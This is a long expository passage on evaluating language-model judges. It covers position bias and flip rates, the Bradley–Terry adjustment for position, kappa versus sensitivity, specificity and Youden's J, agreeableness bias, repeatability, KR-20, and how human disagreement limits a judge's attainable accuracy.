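With a gap Δ of 0.2, the stronger item should win 55% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is unsurprising. With a gap of 3, it should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence of a mistake. Reversing a verdict changes the log probability the model assigns to it by exactly Δ. An ordinary flip rate counts all reversals equally, but by this measure a reversal at a gap of 3 counts 15 times as much as one at 0.2.

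Brocai and Becker first tested this in a simulation. Every simulated judge agreed with the human verdict on 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors were on clear pairs instead of close ones.

Six small models ranked 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, comparing them in pairs. Each model saw the pairs in both orders, and human ratings measured how far apart the two items were. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the quarter of pairs with the closest ratings and 96% of the quarter with the widest gaps. On both tasks, all six models were more consistent when the items were further apart.

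Gemma-3-4B was swayed most by order. On the school texts, it kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order was swapped, and whenever its verdict changed, it had picked the first text both times. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Yet their final rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was still consistent on nearly half of the clearest pairs, and those verdicts were enough to put the texts roughly in order, although it could not separate the texts in the middle of the ranking.

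Across the 12 combinations of model and task, consistency on the clearest pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90). Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56, which was not statistically significant. These results suggest that a team choosing a judge for ranking should look first at flips on clear pairs, though 12 data points are too few to show that overall consistency is uninformative.

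In the experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's order bias also reversed between the school texts and the essays. When its verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first item 97% of the time on the school texts and 3% of the time on the essays.

The argument that flips on close pairs do little harm is weaker when two answers look close to the judge but one is right and the other is wrong. JudgeBench consists of such pairs, so indecision between equally good answers can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 38% flip rate there. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their argument matters less for tasks with objective answers. They also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and leaderboards compare models of nearly equal ability.

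Even a consistent verdict on a hard question can be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench and compared their first verdict on each pair with the label. On pairs where the verdict flipped when the order changed, the first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time. A rate near half is almost guaranteed there, because a judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders. On pairs where the verdict did not flip, it was right only 60% to 69% of the time, so an order check would miss many of these judges' wrong answers.

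### When position bias looks like poor judgment

Some ranking systems pool verdicts from many judges and give more weight to those that respond more strongly to differences in quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that position bias can distort these weights even when every judge sees the answers in both orders.

Their method adds a position term to the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers have quality scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that the judge picks the first is

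1 / (1 + exp(−[γ(s₁ − s₂) + β])).

γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its bias towards the answer shown first. The full method also adjusts for answer length and for a judge's preference for models from its own family.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and one answer is a point better than the other. With no position bias, the better answer wins 73% of the time. If the judge instead has a position bias that makes it choose the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, the better answer wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, for an average of 60%. Someone who fits the model to these averages without accounting for position will conclude that quality has little effect on the judge's choices.

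When answers are similar in quality, ignoring position shrinks the judge's estimated sensitivity to about 1 − D² of its true value. D is the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share on which it picks the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the estimate is about 36% of the true value. Averaging the two orders removes the first answer's unfair advantage, but it can't recover the information lost when position decided the verdict.

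Liu and colleagues tested the formula on published judgments from 18 judges. They estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions and its sensitivity on another. Of the 15 judges for which the comparison was possible, 14 had higher sensitivity once the model included position. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The sizes of the changes closely matched the formula.

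One judge in that group, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments when it saw the same two answers in both orders. Without a position term, it ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity. In the test on separate questions, its adjusted sensitivity was zero. When position decides nearly every verdict, the verdicts provide very little information for estimating anything else.

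Adjusting for answer position can change which other judges are kept and how chatbots rank. On a different dataset, a rule that drops the three least sensitive of 20 judges would have removed Mixtral 8x7B before the adjustment but kept it afterward, when it ranked 15th. On MT-Bench, the statistical model that omitted position ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4. Adding position put GPT-4 first and ranked all six chatbots in the same order as 1,689 human votes.

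This helps people who combine many judges into a ranking. It helps much less when a team acts on single verdicts, because a higher estimated sensitivity doesn't change the verdicts the judge has already given. The quality scores also come from the judges' own verdicts, so "sensitivity" partly means agreement with the rest of the panel. The human votes on MT-Bench are the main outside check.

### Evidence that position bias has faded

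Soumik (2026) reports a much more reassuring result in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same main title as the paper by Shi and colleagues. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, position bias was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Style bias was far larger. Given the same content in plain prose and in a version with headings, bullet points and bold text, four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10.

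Soumik found that the models favored formatted answers more than people did. The four models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Position can't explain the result, because Soumik ran the pairs in both orders. The human comparison is small, and Soumik was one of the annotators, but the gap is large. Swapping the answers wouldn't reveal this bias or a bias toward longer answers.

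Soumik's finding on position is much weaker because the test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed the judge to call a tie. A model can get a perfect score just by detecting that the texts are the same. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers but very often changed their verdicts when the order of merely similar answers was swapped.

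Soumik's other results show that order still mattered. In one part of the study, each judge compared 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and any disagreement between the two runs counted as a tie. This raised the share of ties from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. The added ties are pairs where the judge named a winner in the first run and gave a different verdict after the swap. The increase is substantial, though a little of it may be ordinary noise.

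The same rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a test where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Soumik concludes that teams should avoid swapping on such material. But the scoring counted every tie as an error, whereas on pairs where the verdict flips with the order, a single verdict is right about half the time. The 11-point drop means GPT-4o was right in the first order but not in both on about 11% of pairs. If it was right only in the second order equally often, about 22% of its verdicts depended on the order. That is a good reason to run the check, even if turning every disagreement into a tie is a poor way to use the result. Soumik separates "position bias" from "position sensitivity" for this reason, but the headline figure covers only position bias.

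### Newer judges and unfamiliar material

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), an October study, provides better evidence of progress. It included five language models from 2026, none of which exceeded its threshold for a bias, and it concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from such judges. However, eight of the typed decision models it tested exceeded the threshold. This class includes Jev, the judge mentioned earlier that returns a label and a confidence score with no explanation. A team that replaces a large language model with one of these cheaper judges could therefore reintroduce position bias.

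Other comparisons also favour newer models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) used judges to choose between translations, many of them high quality. For Chinese, the order-disagreement score was 51.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model's choice still depended on the order often enough to matter.

Results for one model also vary widely between tasks. GPT-OSS 120B flipped on 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs and 11.5% of JudgeBench pairs. When Zarei and colleagues made it choose between summaries without allowing ties, it flipped on 24%, the lowest rate among their four judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Haiku's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times on 794 of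 them, and the summary shown first both times on just one. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position on the same material.

Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two steadiest judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, but it showed one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026). For that paper, researchers planted a flaw in a copy of each machine-learning experiment design and asked models to choose the better version. Among the pairs where Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. So the model could find the flaw, but whether it acted on it depended on which design came first.

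Some of the variation between studies comes from how testers read the verdict. Villuri and colleagues found that reading it from the first word's probabilities, the shortcut described earlier, overstated position bias in every condition they tried, so those figures are effectively upper limits. They recommend that testers also report how often the judge opens its reply with a verdict. Results also vary with the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4's consistency fell from 65% to 51% when Zheng and colleagues asked it to score both answers instead of naming the better one.

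### Whether the strongest judges still need the check

When a strong 2026 model compares answers to questions it can solve, running every comparison a second time with the answers swapped adds little in daily use. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's JudgeBench rate, the second run would expose about 20 unstable verdicts in every 1,000, and the team would still have to settle each one. The style preferences that Soumik measured are probably a bigger threat to such a judge's results, and the money would be better spent on checking for them.

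It is still well worth testing a judge in both orders before relying on it. Opus 4.6's excellent result on a public benchmark didn't carry over to every kind of comparison, and a team can't tell from the model's name whether its own material resembles JudgeBench or the flawed experiments. The test costs little to run and needs no labels. It should use the team's own pairs, final prompt and intended reasoning setting, and be repeated whenever the model or prompt changes. The sample should include enough close pairs, because almost any judge will look steady on easy ones.

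Even if a judge flips on none of 100 pairs, its true flip rate could be about 3%, because a judge with that rate would show no flips in 100 pairs about one time in twenty.

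## Chance agreement, unequal errors and repeatability

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong, so testers also need to know how often it matches the reference labels. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each verdict is. An accuracy of 75% is well above guessing if two verdicts are equally common, but if nine outputs in ten are good, it is worse than the 90% a judge would score by accepting everything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, while sensitivity and specificity separate the judge's errors on good outputs from its errors on bad ones.

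### Computing kappa

Kappa compares the agreement that testers observe, pₒ, with the agreement they would expect by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The term pₑ is the sum, across all possible verdicts, of the share of items to which the judge gives that verdict times the share that have it as their reference label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

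The invented judge from the earlier sections produced 200 verdicts on 100 pairs, each shown in both orders. It picked the first answer in 59% of them, and the first answer was correct in 50%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.50. The judge was right 75% of the time, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which means its accuracy was halfway between chance agreement and 100%.

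When the labels divide evenly between two verdicts, chance agreement is 50% no matter how the judge leans, and the formula reduces to

κ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

When chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.5, kappa is accuracy on a different scale, and the gap between the two equals the error rate, 1 − accuracy. More generally, the gap is the error rate multiplied by pₑ / (1 − pₑ), so it is large only if the judge makes many errors or chance agreement is high.

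### The claimed gap on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues report a much larger gap between raw agreement and kappa, which they call "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. They explain that MT-Bench has three roughly balanced labels (A, B and tie), so chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

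The arithmetic doesn't support this. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.775, which is 7.5 points below the raw agreement. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%. That could happen if the judge and the raters both gave one particular verdict more than 80% of the time, but not with balanced labels.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement to exclude pairs the human rater called ties. Their kappa appears to include those pairs, since they describe its labels as three-way. Ties are hard to match, so including them lowers agreement before any correction for chance.

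Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported GPT-4's agreement with people both with and without ties, and their results suggest how much this choice matters. Without ties, agreement was 85% and chance agreement was 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.70. With ties, agreement was 66% and chance agreement was 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49. The gap between 85% agreement without ties and a kappa of 0.49 with ties is 36 points, within the range that Norman and colleagues found. Only 15 of those points come from correcting for chance, and the other 21 come from including ties.

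This reconstruction is approximate because Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie when it changed with the answer order. Raw agreement with ties included would settle the question, but Norman and colleagues don't report it.

Their RewardBench results fit the simple formula much better. RewardBench has no tied labels, and they shuffled the answers, so the two labels were about equally common. GPT-5.4's accuracy of 94.0% predicts a kappa of 0.880, and the reported value is 0.879. For all 21 judges, the prediction is within 0.05 of the reported kappa. The overstatement on RewardBench ranges from about 6 points for the best judges to 21 for the worst, as expected if it mostly reflects their error rates. This conflicts with Norman and colleagues' conclusion that the size of the overstatement depends on the benchmark and not on the judge.

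There is a smaller discrepancy on JudgeBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 96.4% implies a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported value is 0.84. The two figures would be consistent if about 5% of its verdicts were ties or unreadable, and accuracy excluded them while kappa counted them as mismatches. Its accuracy over all pairs would then be about 92%, which is still excellent. The discrepancy shows why a report should state which items each figure includes.

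Norman and colleagues are right that reports of raw agreement should include a chance baseline. But most of a judge's apparent skill on MT-Bench is not luck, even though the 33-to-41-point gap seems to suggest it is.

### How a lenient judge gets a high score

Chance correction still combines all errors into one number. When a judge accepts or rejects single outputs, it can make two kinds of mistake, and they often have very different consequences. Four measures keep track of them:

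- Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts.
- Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is zero for a judge that can't tell good from bad, and one for a perfect judge.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, and a team tests it on 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are good. It accepts 864 of the good outputs and rejects 25 of the bad ones, so its accuracy is 88.9%. Its balanced accuracy is only 60.5%, J is 0.21, and kappa is about 0.25. It accepts 75 of the 100 bad outputs, and 36 of the 61 outputs it rejects are good. If the team kept only the outputs the judge accepted, the share of bad outputs would fall from 10% to 8%.

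The table shows what happens when the same judge meets test sets with different shares of good outputs.

| Good outputs in the test set | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.1% | 60.5% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 88.9% | 60.5% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95.3% | 60.5% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Accuracy ranges from 32% to 95% even though the judge's behaviour stays the same. Kappa also changes, but not in a single direction. Balanced accuracy and J don't change because each averages over good and bad outputs separately.

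The same measures work for pairwise judging. The invented judge is right on 84% of pairs when the correct answer comes first and 66% when it comes second. If we treat "the first answer is better" as equivalent to a good output, these figures are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Its balanced accuracy is then 75%, the same as its order-balanced accuracy, and J is 0.50, the same as kappa.

### Evidence that judges are too agreeable

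The figures for the lenient judge are based on a real pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The study had expert labels for the feedback from six of the models.

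Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. AICET's project summary, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, calls this agreeableness bias. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could reach about 92.5% accuracy by accepting everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Its J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a more lenient judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. If 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, however, Gemini's accuracy would be about 82% and the lenient judge's about 91%. A team choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the lenient judge, even though Gemini rejects about twice as much of the invalid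 feedback.

Adding more judges helped less than one might expect. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A stricter rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges did, raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting rule would have caught them.

The study covered a single task, and its newest judges date from 2025. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in newer models on very different material. They reduced papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to research proposals with the results removed, then asked twelve models whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The set included 641 proposals with high soundness and 458 with low soundness, based on the conference reviewers' soundness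 scores.

With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. A strict prompt told the models to assume low soundness unless the proposal was clearly strong. This lowered the approval rate to 19.9% for unsound proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones.

The average J was 0.18 with the standard prompt and 0.16 with the strict one. On average, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, without making them better at telling the two apart.

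Individual models responded very differently, though. Claude Opus 4.6's J rose from 0.25 to 0.39. GPT-5.4 had the highest J under the standard prompt, 0.39, but under the strict prompt it rejected every proposal and its J fell to zero. Its false-positive rate, the share of bad items it approved, also fell to zero, so a team that tracked only false positives would have thought the strict prompt had fixed the judge.

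The labels in SoundnessBench have a weakness because the reviewers saw the full papers, including the results, while the models saw only the plans. To check whether this mattered, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the weakness in the labels explains little of the models' bias toward approval.

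Specificity also depends on how obvious the faults are. Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments in 100 sound proposals, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model had approved 35% of the unsound proposals with naturally occurring flaws. A team that tests its judge only on glaring errors will overestimate how many subtle ones the judge will catch.

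### Choosing between J and kappa

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the case for J. Their work, mostly from Meta, concerns teams that use a judge to compare systems by how often each produces some kind of output, such as a policy violation or a correct answer. If x is the true share of good outputs, the share that the judge accepts is

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

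If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the measured difference between them is J times the true difference. For example, the lenient judge accepts 93.9% of outputs from a system with 90% good outputs and 91.8% from one with 80%, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.1. Unlike kappa, J therefore has a direct meaning when the judge is used to compare systems. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J, and Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because people find its scale more familiar.

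The choice of measure can decide which judge a team adopts. One published example compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is also higher for B, at 0.42 against 0.38.

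A caught 16 more violations than B but raised 64 more false alarms, so it is the better gate only if missing one violation is worse than raising four false alarms. J doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is, and Collot and colleagues advise looking at the separate error rates as well.

J also leaves out random variation, which weakens another of their examples. In that test, 20% of responses were violations. Judge A caught 25% of the violations and cleared 97.5% of the other responses, for a J of 0.225. Judge B caught 20% of the violations and raised no false alarms, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But B flags 4% of responses and A flags 7%, and B's lower rate varies less from sample to sample.

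A fairer comparison divides J by the standard deviation of a single verdict, √(y(1 − y)), which gives 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B. To detect a small difference between two systems with violation rates near 20%, a team using A would need about a third more responses than a team using B, so B would be the better judge for this task despite its lower J.

J still does well over many cases. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates, then checked which judge ranked five systems most accurately. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75% of the time and plain accuracy 68%. They left kappa out of the simulation but argue against it on two grounds: it measures consistency between two raters, and correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known.

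The second point holds for a unit test or a planted fault. It is much weaker for human preferences, where there may be no true answer and the reference label is another person's opinion. Kappa is useful there because testers can also calculate it for two people on the same items and compare the judge's kappa with theirs. On MT-Bench with ties included, people agreed with each other on 63% of first replies and 67% of second replies. If chance agreement is one third, those rates give kappas of about 0.44 and 0.51. GPT-4's kappa was 0.49, which is about what a second human rater would get on this material, even though it may look mediocre.

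In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) group items by how much the human raters agreed, then compare the judge with a rater held out from the panel within each group. This can reveal errors that an overall kappa obscures, since a judge could match people on average while missing some verdicts on which everyone agrees. Those misses are harder to excuse than a different opinion on a close call.

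For a judge that accepts or rejects outputs against objective labels, a report should give sensitivity and specificity first, then Youden's J as a summary. When the labels are opinions, kappa is worth reporting if the same table also gives the kappa between human raters.

### A judge can be repeatable and wrong

Test–retest reliability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it is run several times on the same inputs. Some teams treat this consistency as evidence of quality, but it doesn't establish validity, which is whether the judge measures the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will repeat its verdicts perfectly, however good or bad the answers are.

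Norman and colleagues found a less extreme case among the 17 judges they ran repeatedly. They measured test–retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two runs. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the group on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias of all 21 judges in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second on both measures. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, although the two results do not contradict each other, because a judge can repeat the same biased choice on every run.

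Among three judges tested on JudgeBench, the most repeatable was also the least accurate. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical test–retest reliability (0.979 and 0.978), but Qwen picked the correct answer 65% of the time and Gemini 96%. MiniMax M2.7 was much less repeatable, at 0.878, but had an accuracy of 87%.

Repeatability sets an upper limit on accuracy because, as with flips, the error rate must be at least half the rate at which runs disagree. Unstable verdicts are therefore a good reason to distrust a judge. Repeatability sets no lower limit on accuracy, so a judge shouldn't be trusted just because its verdicts are stable.

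### Why internal consistency can't isolate the judge

Another kind of reliability statistic comes from educational testing. Suppose students take a test of ten questions, each marked right or wrong. If the questions measure the same ability, students who get one right will tend to get the others right too. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures this internal consistency:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²).

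K is the number of questions, pⱼ is the share of students who get question j right, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the questions are unrelated, the variance of the totals is the sum of the question variances, and the coefficient is about zero. If students who do well on some questions tend to do well on the others, the totals spread out more and the coefficient rises towards one.

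The formula also works on a judge's verdicts. When a judge grades answers against a checklist, the answers replace the students and the checklist points replace the questions. Because the calculation needs only one run and no reference labels, evaluators may want to use the result as an easy measure of the judge's reliability.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested that reading with 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Zhu constructed each answer to contain chosen claims from a checklist of ten, so the labels had no errors. Where a claim was missing, the answer often said something different on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and 180 of its outputs were readable.

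KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels. A perfect judge would have scored almost exactly the same on these answers, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the judge was mediocre.

The near-match was partly luck. Haiku got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and Zhu calculated that independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised the coefficient again. The answers left after removing unreadable outputs came from only 13 questions, so the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074. The experiment shows that we can't tell from a KR-20 of 0.52 whether the judge made errors, but it doesn't show that errors have no effect on KR-20.

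In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 when those chances ranged from 10% to 90%. A team could therefore make its judge look much more reliable just by adding very good and very bad answers to the test. In another comparison, KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate that graded a more varied set of answers.

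A single judge fills in the whole table of verdicts, with a row for each answer and a column for each checklist point. The data can show how answers differ and how points differ, but there is no second judge to compare with the first. If the judge is too generous to one answer, that answer looks better than it is, and if it is too generous on one point, that point looks easier. Its other errors look like ordinary irregularity in the answers. A more careful calculation can't separate the judge's errors from real variation, because the table doesn't contain the information needed.

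Zhu found a related problem with a statistic that is even easier to mistake for accuracy. The Livingston–Lewis method estimates how often a pass or fail would match a test-taker's true standing, treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, it estimated accuracy at 81% for the judge and 78% for the error-free labels. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched those labels 93% of the time. The estimates are lower because the method counts chance variation in which claims are on the checklist as error, so even a perfect judge scores well below 100%.

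These statistics are still useful when writing a checklist. KR-20 can show whether the checklist's points rank answers consistently, and the Livingston–Lewis method estimates whether an answer would pass with a different sample of points. However, neither measures the judge's errors.

Measured against the labels, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of the ones that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those. If every verdict in the 30 unreadable outputs counted as wrong, the error rate would rise from 4.72% to 18.3%.

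Without labels, a team can learn about the judge only by changing it in some way. Repeating the same prompt measures random variation between runs. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores twice, which produced a coefficient of 1.000 but does not show whether the scores were right. Rewording the instructions while keeping the answers and checklist fixed is more informative, because it shows how much the verdicts depend on the wording. Zhu simulated such a study with 210 answers and three wordings. The estimated effect of wording was right on average but varied so much between simulated studies that three wordings would be too few for a precise estimate.

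## Whether a judge's accuracy carries over to new cases

All the measures described so far come from testing a judge on particular items with particular labels. If either changes, the judge's accuracy can change, even if its model, prompt and settings stay the same. A team that expects a judge reported as "75% accurate" to do as well in its own work is assuming that its items, and its idea of a right answer, resemble those in the test.

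### How human disagreement limits the score

A perfect judge scores 100% when labels come from an objective check, but even the best possible judge usually scores less when they come from people's preferences, because it can't match two raters who prefer different answers.

The rate at which raters agree with each other shows roughly how high a judge could score. Suppose that a share r of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair, and that testers take the label from one rater at random. The best strategy for a judge is always to choose the more popular answer, which matches the label with probability r. Two raters agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². If r is the same for every pair and raters agree at a rate A, the highest possible accuracy is

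(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If raters instead agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the highest possible accuracy is A. Any other mixture of pairs gives a limit between these two values.

Leaving out ties, the human raters on MT-Bench agreed with each other 81% of the time, so the highest score a judge could get against their labels is somewhere between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% was therefore close to the limit. A judge that follows majority taste can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, because only one person's individual taste affects each comparison instead of two people's.

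The invented judge from the earlier sections has an order-balanced accuracy of 75%, which is 25 points below a perfect score when the labels are objective. If the labels were preferences on which raters agreed 81% of the time, the judge would be only 6 to 14 points below the best possible score.

### A small test with expert labels

Agreement can be very low even among experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

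Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the discussion pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 49% overall, but 68% for revised preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these preferences and required a gap of at least two points between the two scores. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166.

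These rules left 92 pairs. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers in the other discussion pair and found 77% agreement on the 85 pairs they could check. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels.

Both figures come from unusually clear cases. On the full set of proposals, where experts agreed with each other about half the time, a judge's accuracy against any one expert's labels would mean very little.

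The test is also small. With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's score of 60% is at the top of that range. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% nearly half the time. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

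The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so there is probably a real gap, but its size is very uncertain. That margin is too narrow because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals, so they aren't independent.

The overall score also combines two kinds of pair on which accuracy differed widely. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that result and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

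Models that did well on other tests did not always do well on this one. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which could be luck, since luck is an unlikely explanation only for scores under about 40%. A consistent habit, such as rewarding proposals for answering the question, could also push a judge below 50%.

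On the forum LessWrong, readers of *TASTE* questioned its comparison of models with researchers. One pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgments. A member of the *TASTE* team agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

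The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill, designing experiments, by its results. Models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. Designing experiments and judging proposals are different tasks, so this doesn't contradict the 60%. But it is a good reason not to conclude from a low score on preference labels that models have poor research judgment in general.

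### When more than one rating is defensible

Sometimes a careful rater would accept either of two ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. A sarcastic reply, for example, might be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. Most tests force raters to choose one option, so they don't record that a rater would also have accepted the other. Raters can instead mark every rating they consider reasonable, which the paper calls a response set.

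Forcing a choice between two ratings can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose people consider 20 of 100 replies toxic, 60 harmless and 20 open to either reading, and rate the ambiguous ones harmless when they have to choose. Judge A marks the same 20 replies as both toxic and harmless when allowed to, but rates them toxic when it has to choose. Judge B rates them harmless in both cases. On forced choices, B agrees with people on all 100 replies and A on only 80. But if the organisation wants to hold back any reply that a reasonable person could find toxic, A makes the right decision on all 100 when it can mark both ratings, while B lets through the 20 ambiguous replies.

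No statistic calculated from the forced choices alone can show this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that many different patterns of response sets can produce the same forced choices, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable.

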